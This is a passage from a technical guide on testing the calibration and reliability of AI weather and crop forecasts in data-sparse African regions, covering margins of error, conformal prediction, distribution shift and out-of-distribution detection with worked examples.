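If the true frequency of an event is p and an evaluator has n independent cases, the observed frequency will usually (95% of the time) fall within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For forecasts of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 30 cases and 3 points with 900. With 30 cases, rain could fall on 55% or 85% of the days when a perfectly calibrated model forecast a 70% chance of it.

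Suppose a station has a 120-day rainy season and a tenth of its daily forecasts give a 70% chance of rain. That is 12 such forecasts a season, so it takes two and a half seasons to collect 30 of them and 75 seasons to collect 900. Forecasts of when the rains will start are even harder to test, because each place has only one start per season.

Adding stations helps less than it seems to, because the same weather systems affect many of them. If the outcomes at n stations have a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

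n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

On a given day, a hundred stations with a correlation of 0.3 between them provide about as much information as three independent stations. A thousand would also provide about as much as three, because the effective number of stations can't exceed 1/0.3. Matching 900 independent cases would take about 276 days of 70% forecasts at all hundred stations, and only if each day's outcomes were unrelated to the next day's.

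Forecast misses on successive days are related, as Mariya (2026) found in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*. The study checked 90% intervals for temperature around the world, using three years of daily forecasts from a small neural network and ERA5 as the reference. When a ten-day forecast missed in one grid cell, the next day's forecast missed there 44% of the time. After Mariya shuffled the order of the days, that figure was 11%.

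The grid cells were also related to one another. If they had been independent, the grid would have counted as about 1,660 cells, after allowing for their different sizes. But the share of cells covered each day varied as much as it would with 432 independent cells for forecasts one day ahead, and 256 for forecasts ten days ahead. Each grid cell is about 625 km across at the equator, so Kenya would fill only one and a half. For large-scale temperature errors, a whole country's stations may therefore amount to little more than one independent case a day. Rain varies more from place to place, so an evaluator should learn more about rain from a national network.

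Treating every reading as independent makes the margin of error much too small. Mariya instead used a block bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 30-day runs of forecasts at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Because each run stays intact, the variation between the recalculated results accounts for errors that persist from one day to the next.

### Observation errors can reverse the verdict

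Thermometer errors can make a well-calibrated ensemble look overconfident when its spread is compared with its error. If its spread and true error are both 2°C and the thermometers add unrelated errors of 1.5°C, the apparent error is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5°C. The ratio of spread to apparent error is then 0.8 instead of 1.

Dirkson and Buehner describe the usual correction, which subtracts the variance of the observation error from the mean squared error. Here, 6.25 − 2.25 leaves 4, and the ensemble passes. But the result depends on knowing the size of the observation error. If the evaluator assumed 1°C, the apparent error would be 2.3°C and the ensemble would still look overconfident, while assuming 2°C would reduce the apparent error to 1.5°C and make the ensemble look too cautious. The estimate of observation error also has to include the mismatch between a station and its grid cell, which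 can be larger than the instrument's own error.

A reanalysis can cause the opposite mistake, making an overconfident ensemble look well calibrated. Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 2°C and a true error of 2.5°C, and that 1.5°C of the error was learned from ERA5 and is independent of the rest. Scoring against ERA5 hides the learned error, so the measured error is 2°C and matches the spread.

Worryingly, leading AI ensembles look overconfident even against ERA5. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) tested GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, on temperature and rainfall from 2022 to 2024. It used ERA5 as the truth for everything except NeuralGCM's rainfall, which it checked against IMERG. The models' ranges were generally too narrow, and coverage (the share of outcomes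 inside the range) was worse for extremes. GenCast's temperature forecasts needed especially large corrections over India and the Andes, as did AIFS-ENS's over central Africa. Coverage would probably be even lower against thermometers in those places.

### Recalibrating by climate zone

Nath and colleagues recalibrated every model with isotonic distributional regression before comparing them on three African rainfall products. This method turns a single predicted amount into a set of probabilities, based on what followed similar forecasts in the past. Its only assumption about the shape of the relationship between forecast and rainfall is that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of heavy rain.

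Suppose a model forecast 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm on 100 days each, and more than 10 mm fell on 5%, 20%, 10% and 40% of those days, respectively. Rain above 10 mm was less frequent after the 6 mm forecasts than after the 4 mm forecasts, so the method merges the two groups and gives both a 15% chance. Repeating this for every other threshold produces a complete forecast distribution. Nath and colleagues could therefore compare GraphCast's single forecasts with the ensembles. They recalibrated only each ensemble's average, which worked better than using all its members.

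The method needs many past cases, especially of heavy rain. Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024) used it on African rainfall in *Physics-Based vs Data-Driven 24-Hour Probabilistic Forecasts of Precipitation* and note that the resulting distributions contain only amounts that occurred in the training record. If the wettest day in a short record had 60 mm, the recalibrated forecast gives 80 mm zero probability, even though that much rain may cause the flood people most need to be warned about.

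Nath and colleagues enlarged their sample by pooling all the grid cells in the same climate zone. They fitted a separate recalibration for each zone, model, lead time and rainfall product, and tested it on years left out of the fitting. Pooling assumes that a given forecast needs the same correction throughout a zone. They expect this assumption to be least accurate where the climate changes over short distances, as in the Ethiopian Highlands and the Rift Valley.

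Opposite errors within a zone can cancel out. For example, a model might give a 70% chance of rain equally often in two districts, with rain following 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. The combined frequency is 70%, so the reliability diagram looks perfect and recalibration changes nothing, although the forecast is wrong by 20 points in both districts. Checking each district separately with 30 independent cases would probably reveal errors that large, but reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 320 cases per district.

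In Mariya's results, one interval width for the entire world covered about 94% of outcomes, slightly more than the intended 90%. The intervals were wider than necessary in the tropics but covered only about 70% of outcomes in some regions at middle and high latitudes. Setting the width separately for each cell made coverage much more even, but required 730 past forecasts with known outcomes in every cell.

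Scores calculated after recalibration may also describe a different forecast from the one users receive. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) explains that a potential score stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of a model's output, because the method uses only the order of the forecasts. If a model doubled every rainfall amount, its potential score would not change, but anyone reading the raw forecast would expect twice as much rain. Nath and colleagues therefore treat the recalibrated score as an estimate of what a weather service could achieve with suitable processing. They think this estimate is probably too optimistic for the first few days and too pessimistic for longer forecasts.

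Recalibrating each grid cell separately also does not account for how cells vary together. A forecast may correctly give two neighbouring valleys a 30% chance of heavy rain each, but a flood forecaster downstream needs to know how likely it is to fall in both at once.

### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction builds intervals with a guaranteed average coverage, however poor the model is. In the simplest version, an evaluator sorts the sizes of past errors from smallest to largest. With 99 errors, the 90% interval is the new forecast plus or minus the 90th smallest. If that error is 3°C, a forecast of 28°C gets an interval of 25 to 31°C.

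If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This guarantee holds for any distribution of errors and even for a poor model, although a poor model's intervals will be wide.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of past errors, so coverage from any one set can fall below 90%. With 99 past errors, true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with nine, by about 9 points. With eight or fewer, the method's 90% interval is infinitely wide.

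Coverage is also an average over days and places. Mariya's intervals for individual cells covered close to 90% of outcomes overall, but on one day in twenty they covered at most 86 to 88% of the globe. Most of the excess variation in coverage came from days when errors were large across much of the world. The shortfall is modest globally, but it could be far greater for one country on a bad day.

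Asch and colleagues used an online version that keeps adjusting the range. For a 90% interval, each miss widens the range by nine times as much as each success narrows it, so the range settles where one forecast in ten misses. This works without exchangeability, and average coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days. Average coverage alone is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who gave an unlimited range on nine days and a range that could not contain the outcome on the tenth would also achieve 90%. Asch and colleagues rule this out by showing that the CRPS hardly changed. Coverage of extremes improved on average but still fell short, and the coverage guarantee does not apply to them.

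The adjustment needs the outcome of every forecast. Asch and colleagues could make it everywhere because ERA5 has a value for every grid cell, but their intervals are therefore guaranteed to include only ERA5's values at the stated rate. Where ERA5 is biased, the intervals could include thermometer readings much less often.

### When the target region is different

A weather service with no observed outcomes of its own might use prediction intervals calibrated in another region, but the new cases would not be exchangeable with the old ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage falls when the target population has a larger share of difficult cases. Suppose 80% of past forecasts were for lowlands, where the intervals covered 95% of outcomes, and 20% were for highlands, where they covered 70%. Overall coverage would be 90%, but it would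 fall to 75% in a region with the opposite mix.

In the maize study of five African countries, the best model had an error of 1.53 t/ha when tested on a random sample and 1.85 t/ha in countries left out of training. If the errors were roughly normal, 90% intervals based on the random test would extend 2.5 t/ha above and below each prediction and cover about 83% of yields in the unseen countries. Coverage would be lower in Rwanda, the hardest country to predict. The intervals would also be nearly useless for planning, since each would be wider than the gap between the highest and lowest national averages.

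Coverage can fall far below an interval's stated level. *SteelAgent* (2026), a study of steel rather than weather or crops, tested 90% intervals for tensile strength on a data source left out entirely, and they covered 37.6% of the measurements. Across the study's tests, coverage ranged from 37.6% to 91.0%, while the average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals. A user could not have told from the width that the intervals were failing.

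Weighted conformal prediction, introduced by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019, corrects for a difference in the mix of cases between the past data and the target region. It weights each past error by how common that kind of case is in the target region relative to the past data. In the example, highland errors get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and lowland errors 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the interval must include 90% of the total weight. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), this restores the guarantee when the weights are known. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate them.

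*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out two further assumptions. The first is that outcomes depend on the inputs in the same way in both regions. Weights cannot correct for differences that the inputs do not show, such as fertiliser use. The second is that every kind of input in the target region can also occur in the calibration data.

If such inputs are possible but rare, the method at least exposes the problem by giving an infinite interval. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that a 90% interval becomes infinite when the new case's weight exceeds 10% of the total, including its own. With one highland forecast among 100 past cases, each highland case would get a weight of 80. A new one would then hold 44% of the total, so its interval would be infinite. This doesn't help a farmer, but it correctly shows the weather service that it has too little evidence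 about highlands.

Even when the assumptions hold, a small sample can leave coverage below the target. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) ran 10,000 simulated trials with 200 calibration cases each and a target of at most 10% misses. Two methods that ignored the shift missed 13 to 14% of the time on average. Weighting reduced the average to 9.5%, but 43% of trials still exceeded 10%. A more cautious version reduced that share to 5%, with intervals 22% wider. A weather service has only one calibration set, so the wider intervals may be worthwhile.

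### An AI ensemble scored in West Africa

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, scored an AI ensemble region by region, including two regions with few stations. They built it from Aardvark Weather, a model that forecasts directly from satellite, station, ship and balloon measurements rather than from an analysis. Aardvark gives a single forecast, so they added random variation to two of its parts to produce an ensemble of 49, which they tested on 337 forecasts from 2018. The table compares the error of the ensemble's average with that of the original model at weather stations.

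| Region | Stations | Temperature error | Wind speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | About 60 | Little difference at most lead times | 8–16% lower |
| Pacific | About 30 | Up to 13% higher on days 2 to 4 | Up to 11% higher at most lead times to day 6 |
| Mainland US | Dense network | 2–12% lower | 13–18% lower |
| Europe | Dense network | Lower from day 3 | Up to 6% higher on days 1 to 3, lower from day 6 |

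They also calculated the forecasts' economic value to someone who can pay to avoid a loss, on a scale where climatology scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. For unusually warm weather in West Africa, the ensemble's peak value was 0.37 one day ahead and 0.29 five days ahead, compared with 0.06 and 0.03 for the original model. Some of this gain comes from having probabilities, since a single forecast gives every user the same yes or no. The peak values apply only to users whose costs and losses best suit the forecast.

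Calibration was fairly good overall. Against ERA5, the ratio of spread to error fell from 1.03 on day 1 to 0.93 on day 10. At stations it was 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature, which suggests mild overconfidence. Almeida and colleagues think the part of the model that converts gridded forecasts to station forecasts should also add some spread. They give no ratio for West Africa as a whole, but their map of stations shows overconfidence in temperature almost everywhere, especially on land.

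The West African figures are still useful evidence because they come from real stations in a region with few of them. Almeida and colleagues also average each region's scores before estimating the uncertainty, so they don't treat neighbouring stations as independent. But the test covers a single year. "Unusually warm" means the warmest tenth of days, roughly 34 of 337, and many of those probably belonged to the same hot spells. The station tests did not include rain, so they are little help in judging whether a farmer can trust a forecast chance of rain.

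### Reporting uncertainty that was tested elsewhere

A weather service that publishes a 70% forecast for an untested district should say where its 70% forecasts were tested. A useful report would list the places, years and reference data used, and state whether the model was trained on those data. It would include a margin of error that accounts for correlated stations and days, and results for each region as well as the pooled figure. If the reference data contain errors, it would state their assumed size and show how the result changes if they are smaller or larger. It would also give scores for the forecasts users actually receive, alongside any recalibrated ones.

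The most informative figure for a new district is usually the range of results in regions left out of the calibration. An invented example might read:

> When we forecast a 70% chance of rain at 40 stations in Kenya and Uganda, it rained 63% of the time (margin 52 to 74%, based on the equivalent of about 75 independent cases). In regions left out of the calibration, the figure ranged from 48 to 81%. We have not tested these forecasts in South Sudan.

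A shorter version for a farmer in South Sudan could read, "Rain is likely, but we have not yet checked these forecasts in your area." If the untested district has conditions found in none of the tested regions, such as high mountains, the report should include this, because even the range from 48 to 81% may be too narrow there.

The service should also decide in advance what evidence would make it withdraw its claim. Suppose it publishes 90% intervals and collects 40 independent outcomes. If the intervals are correct, there is about a 4% chance that eight or more outcomes will fall outside them. If true coverage is only 75%, the chance is about 82%. Forty outcomes would therefore probably be enough to detect a shortfall that large, though collecting 40 independent ones could take several seasons.

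## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A weather service can warn users about untested conditions only if it knows where those conditions occur. High mountains are easy to spot, but unusual combinations of conditions are harder. For example, a district may have the rainfall of one training region and the soils of another, when no training region had both. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike those in the training data. It doesn't require observed outcomes, so a service can use it wherever it can run the model.

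### How detectors work

The most direct detector measures how far a new input is from the nearest training example. A field with much more rain than any in a crop model's training data would be far from every training example.

Another way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train an ensemble of models on the same data and flag inputs for which their predictions differ. A random forest, a common method for mapping crops and vegetation, needs no extra models for this because it already averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees. But the trees can agree and all be wrong. For a field wetter than any in the training data, each tree predicts roughly what it predicts for the wettest fields it was trained on. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) gives an example in which a random forest's prediction intervals stay equally wide however far the input moves beyond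 the training data.

Density scores measure how many training examples lie near the new input. Unlike the distance to the nearest example, they distinguish a field with a hundred close neighbours from one whose only close neighbour is an isolated and perhaps odd example.

With a neural network, an evaluator can measure distance or density in feature space, using the numbers the network computes internally instead of the raw inputs. This works better for images, because two photographs of the same field can differ in thousands of pixels. But a network mainly keeps the features that helped it predict the training outcomes, so it may discard a difference that matters in a new region.

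### The area of applicability, step by step

Meyer and Pebesma use distance to map a model's area of applicability, where its average error should be about the same as in cross-validation. In cross-validation, an evaluator splits the data into groups called folds, holds out one fold at a time, trains on the rest and predicts the held-out cases. The method has six steps:

1. Scale each predictor by subtracting its training average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that millimetres of rain and units of greenness become comparable.
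2. Multiply each scaled predictor by its importance, which is how much the model's squared error rises when someone shuffles that predictor's values.
3. Measure the straight-line distance from the new location to every training example, and keep the shortest.
4. Divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training examples. The result is the dissimilarity index. It is 0 for an exact copy of a training example, and above 1 if the nearest example is further away than two training examples typically are from each other.
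5. Calculate the index for each training example too, using the nearest example outside its own fold, and set a threshold from these values. The 2020 preprint used their 95th percentile, while the published version of *Predicting into unknown space?* (2021) uses the largest value after removing outliers.
6. Calculate the index for every cell of the map and mask the cells above the threshold.

Suppose a maize model has two predictors, seasonal rainfall and a greenness index, and four training fields, one for each combination of 600 or 1,000 mm of rain and a greenness of 0.4 or 0.6. Rainfall averages 800 mm with a standard deviation of 200 mm, and greenness averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so every scaled value is 1 or −1. If greenness has an importance of 2 and rainfall has an importance of 1, the weighted greenness values are 2 or −2.

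The average distance between pairs of fields is 3.49. When the evaluator holds out one field at a time, the held-out field's nearest neighbour is always 2 away. Every training field therefore has an index of 2/3.49 = 0.57, which is the threshold under either rule.

| New field | Rain (mm) | Greenness | Shortest distance | Index | Area of applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.55 | 1.12 | 0.32 | Inside |
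| B | 1,500 | 0.60 | 2.50 | 0.72 | Outside |
| C | 800 | 0.50 | 2.24 | 0.64 | Outside |
| D | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | Inside |

Field B is wetter than any training field. Field C is average on both predictors, so it would pass a check of each predictor's range, but no training field has a similar pair of values.

The threshold depends on how the fields are divided into folds. Suppose the two fields with a greenness of 0.4 are in one district and the other two are in another. If the evaluator holds out a whole district at a time, the nearest field outside the fold is 4 away, and the threshold rises to 1.15. All four new fields are then inside the area. The error estimate will usually be larger too, because a district with no training fields is harder to predict.

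Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated prediction tasks in Europe. They used real climate data to calculate the quantity to be predicted, so they knew its true value everywhere. In one task with 50 training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The dissimilarity index correlated with the size of the error at 0.71, whereas disagreement among the forest's 500 trees followed a quite different pattern from the errors.

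The simulations were an easier test of the method than real yields would be, though. Climate variables completely determined the simulated values, and the model received all of those variables, so most of its errors came from gaps in the training data. Real yields also depend on seed, fertiliser and pests. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to track errors less closely when the predictors explain less of the outcome.

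### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Researchers disagree about whether test data should be kept far from training data. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, argue that it should. They predicted the mass of trees per hectare in central African forests from satellite images, climate, soil and terrain, using inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries. When they held out random square-kilometre pixels, the squared correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.53, and the typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When they held out whole clusters of pixels, the squared correlation fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5, compared with 82 for predicting the average everywhere.

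Nearby forests tend to have similar biomass, so a randomly chosen test pixel usually has training pixels next to it with almost the same biomass. Ploton and colleagues also removed all training data within a set distance of each test pixel. The squared correlation fell to about 0.15 at 50 km and almost to zero beyond 100 km. A model that received only each pixel's coordinates did about as well as the full model. The satellite and environmental data seem to have helped mainly by revealing where a pixel was, which they did to within about 25 km.

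In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reply that a map's accuracy is its average over all cells, including the many that may lie close to training points. Testing only on cells far from those points leaves out the ones that are easy to predict and makes the map look worse than it is. They took an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of any model. They then drew 500 sets of 500 training cells for each of three sampling patterns.

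Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells were evenly or randomly spread, but it overestimated accuracy when they were clustered. The two spatial methods, which used an exclusion distance of 350 km, underestimated it for all three patterns. Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing on a new random sample of the whole mapped area, which gives an unbiased estimate even if some test points are close to training points.

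Random and spatial cross-validation partly measure different things. Suppose the average error is 1 t/ha in the 30% of a map's cells that are near measured fields and 2 t/ha in the 70% that are far away. Random cross-validation on the measured fields gives about 1 t/ha and spatial cross-validation about 2, while the average for the map is 1.7. An agency adding up a national harvest may care about the whole map, but 2 t/ha is the better guide for a farmer in a district without measurements.

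Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, propose a compromise. They choose folds so that the distances from held-out points to their nearest training points match the distances from locations across the map to theirs. When they repeated and extended the Amazon experiment, this method gave reliable error estimates for random, biased and clustered samples. But when the model had to predict an entirely new region, every form of cross-validation, including spatial, underestimated the error. Counting only the cells inside the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the true error.

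African weather stations and crop measurements are clustered, so random cross-validation will probably understate a model's error there, as both sides of the dispute would expect. Matched folds are a better choice for a country with scattered measurements, but even the most cautious cross-validation may understate the error in a country with none.

### Familiar inputs with different outcomes

Field D in the example has the same rainfall and greenness as a training field, so its dissimilarity index is 0. Suppose the training field yielded 2 t/ha, but farmers around field D plant a different variety that yields 3.5 t/ha at the same greenness. The model will predict about 2 t/ha for field D. Distance and density scores will not flag the field, and other models trained on the same data will probably make similar predictions.

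A detector compares how common each set of inputs, x, is in the two places. The error at field D comes from a change in p(y | x), the probability of each yield, y, given the inputs. A detector that uses only inputs cannot reveal such a change, because the same inputs are compatible with either yield.

Rwanda's maize yields, which models trained on the other four countries predicted badly, may be a real example, and the forest study may be another. In the test with exclusion distances, Ploton and colleagues discarded any test pixel whose conditions fell outside the range of the training data. A range check would therefore have passed every remaining pixel, yet beyond 100 km the model had almost no predictive skill. A distance-based detector might have flagged some of these pixels as unusual combinations of conditions.

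Adding inputs can make some of these failures detectable. If the maize model also received the seed variety, field D would differ from all the training fields, and a detector could flag it. When nobody has recorded the missing factor, geographic distance from the training data is a crude substitute. As Linnenbrink and colleagues point out, a distant region may have different relationships between predictors and outcomes even if its predictor values resemble those in the training data.

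### Testing a detector on hidden data

An evaluator can test a detector without labels from the target region by withholding labelled data from elsewhere. The evaluator removes a region or a class of events from the training data, retrains the model, and runs both the model and the detector on the withheld cases. The evaluator then compares the model's errors on flagged and unflagged cases.

Suppose a detector flags half the fields in a hidden country. If the average error is 2.5 t/ha on flagged fields and 1.0 on the rest, the flags help identify where the forecasts are less accurate. If it is 1.8 t/ha on both, the detector is responding to differences that don't affect accuracy. The share of hidden fields flagged can't distinguish these cases because it is 50% in both, and a detector that flagged every field would score 100% on that measure.

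Testing a detector on one kind of data withheld from training shows only how well it detects that kind of data. A detector that flags mountain areas left out of training may still miss a lowland district with unfamiliar crop varieties.

### An AI model trained without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a version of FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team removed all training data from times when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly the storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three grades. For a control version, the team removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.

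The team trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, running every copy from 51 slightly different starting states. The control version did about as well as the one trained on all the data. Both predicted the storms' strengthening fairly well but underestimated it. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, intensification slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the other two versions had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5, while every forecast from the version trained without strong storms kept it above 980 hPa.

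All three versions were about equally accurate for global weather and for weaker cyclones, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem. Ensemble disagreement would not have revealed it for Lee either, because all 255 forecasts from five separately trained copies wrongly predicted that the storm would stay well below Category 5.

A distance check would have worked for only some of the forecasts. Half began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, when its strength was already outside the training data, and in these the model predicted that the storm would weaken. The rest began a day before it passed 988 hPa, when it still resembled the storms in the training data. Checking each later step of the forecast would have helped little, because the predicted storm never became very different from those in the training data.

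Checking pressure alone could have missed even storms past the threshold, because the training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures that low. Those storms have a different relationship between pressure and wind, and they did not help the model predict tropical cyclones.

Removing strong storms from the training data for just one ocean harmed the forecasts less. A version trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and it matched the fully trained version on three of 13. It had apparently learned from similar storms in other oceans.

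### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues did not need to retrain any models because they used events already missing from the training data. They looked for times in 2020 when ERA5 broke its 1979–2017 record for a grid cell and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each cell and time separately.

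Across all of 2020, GraphCast and another AI model, Fuxi, usually predicted temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. For record-breaking events, HRES beat both of them and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. They also tended to make errors on the same events, so disagreement between AI models is a weak warning sign of these errors.

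Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison was unfair. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so each forecast is an average of the possible outcomes. If 36°C and 42°C are equally likely, the forecast that minimises squared error is 39°C. HRES, a single physical simulation, might show 42°C. Looking only at days that broke a heat record favours forecasts that predict higher temperatures.

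Zhang and colleagues had already partly addressed this objection by repeating the test on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record. HRES still had smaller errors. Averaging does not easily explain that result, because a well-estimated average should do well on squared error when the forecasts determine which cases are included. This test had far fewer cases, but the result suggests that GraphCast had a real weakness.

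Newer AI ensembles do much better. Wessel and colleagues compared GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022, mainly using ECMWF's analysis as the reference. The table gives their results for heat records, and the Brier score improvement is for forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical ensemble | 39–45% | – |
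| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| FGN | 9–17% | 24% |

Tests against station observations confirmed the AI models' advantage. In part of western Central Africa, however, FGN did not improve on the physical ensemble's overall temperature score, and GenCast had similar difficulty. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational AI ensembles improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than across the globe.

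These results are compatible with the FourCastNet experiment, in which Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the entire tropics, so the model could not learn about them from another tropical region. A temperature that breaks the January record in one grid cell, by contrast, may be normal there in March, or in January a few hundred kilometres away, so a model trained on the whole globe may have learned from similar weather. A detector that flagged every local record would therefore produce many needless warnings. Comparing the whole weather pattern with patterns worldwide would produce fewer.

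### What to do with a flagged forecast

A flag means the model's tested accuracy may not apply. The forecast may still be good, so discarding it is not always the best response.

If the evaluator has errors from held-out cases about as unusual as the new input, the service can use them to widen the forecast interval. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes software that relates errors to dissimilarity or to the local density of training data. For example, if held-out fields had a typical error of 0.8 t/ha at a dissimilarity index of 0.5 and 1.4 t/ha at an index of 1, the interval at 1 should be 1.75 times as wide as the interval at 0.5. The evaluator has no errors from which to set a width for inputs more unusual than any held-out case.

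The service could then withhold its forecast. Meyer and Pebesma recommend leaving out predictions outside the area of applicability or treating them with extreme care. They cite a global map of soil worms that shows values for central Africa although none of its training data came from there.

Farmers still have to decide when to sow if a weather service withholds a forecast. The service could publish climatology instead, if flagged forecasts did worse than climatology in the hidden regions. It could also use a physical model, and Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physical models in parallel. But the results for heat records show that the physical forecast is not necessarily safer.

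A cluster of flags can also show where to take new measurements. The dissimilarity index uses only predictors, so a survey team can estimate how much a proposed site would enlarge the area of applicability before visiting it. The team should still measure some places without flags, because only measured outcomes can reveal a change in the relationship between predictors and outcomes. The images of Rwanda's maize fields might have passed every check, but weighing the harvest from even 20 fields would probably have shown that the model's predictions were far too low.

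## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

A detector can flag a district as unfamiliar, but the flag doesn't show how often forecasts there will be wrong. Several methods estimate the error rate without any outcomes from the district. They combine labelled data from elsewhere with the model's inputs and predictions in the district. Researchers have tested most of these methods on classifiers, which choose between categories such as rain and no rain, so each prediction is either right or wrong.

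### Importance weighting

Importance weighting assumes that a new region has the same kinds of cases as the labelled data, but in different proportions. Suppose a model forecasts whether it will rain. Of its labelled cases, 90% come from lowlands, where the model is wrong 10% of the time, and 10% come from highlands, where it is wrong 30% of the time. Its overall error rate is 12%. To estimate the error rate in a region that is 60% highland, an evaluator gives each highland case a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and each lowland case a weight of 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. The weighted error rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%.

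More generally, let p(x) be how common an input x is among the labelled cases and q(x) how common it is in the target region. The weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and the estimate from n labelled cases is

estimated error = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) S(fᵢ, yᵢ)

For a classifier, the score S is 1 if the prediction fᵢ differs from the outcome yᵢ and 0 if it matches. With dozens of input variables, evaluators can't count the cases of each kind, so they usually train a second classifier to distinguish target cases from labelled ones. If the two samples are the same size and this classifier gives a case a probability c of coming from the target, that case's weight is c/(1 − c).

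Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Only 20 of the 200 labels come from the highlands, and the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 53. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 11 percentage points, compared with 6 for 200 labels from the target region. Capping the weights at 5 would raise the effective sample size to about 60 but lower the estimate to 19%, because the highlands would be underweighted.

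The estimate of 22% also assumes that the model is wrong on 30% of highland cases in the new region. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift if the outcomes for any given input stay the same. If the new highlands border a large lake, and the model misses the storms that form over it and gets half of the highland cases wrong, the true error rate is 34%, but the estimate is still 22%. Adding distance from a lake to the inputs would help only if some of the labelled cases came from places near a lake.

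### Thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use the model's own confidence, such as the probability it gives to the category it chose. Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate the model's error rate on the labelled cases.
2. Find the confidence threshold t for which the share of labelled cases below t equals that error rate.
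3. Estimate the error rate in the target region as the share of target cases with confidence below t.

If the model is wrong on 20% of labelled cases and its confidence is below 0.7 on 20% of labelled cases, the threshold is 0.7. If 35% of the predictions in the new region fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate there is 35%. This works only if the share of predictions below the threshold still equals the error rate in the new region, though the predictions below the threshold need not be the wrong ones. A simpler method uses the average confidence as the estimated accuracy, which works only if the model is calibrated in the new region.

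On a benchmark of land use in satellite images, the thresholded estimates missed the true accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.8 for estimates based on average confidence. Across four datasets whose test images showed kinds of object missing from the training data, the thresholded estimates had an average error of 7 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 for familiar kinds.

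Crop maps can easily have the same problem. Suppose a model learned to recognise maize in a district where nobody grows sorghum. In the next district, it labels many sorghum fields as maize with 95% confidence, because the two crops look alike in its images. That confidence is above the threshold, so the method counts all these errors as correct predictions.

### Agreement between models

Agreement between separately trained models is another possible sign of accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of neural networks on familiar and unfamiliar data. On many benchmarks, the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data fell close to a straight line, after a transformation. The rates at which pairs of networks agreed fell on nearly the same line:

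Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(home accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(home agreement) + b

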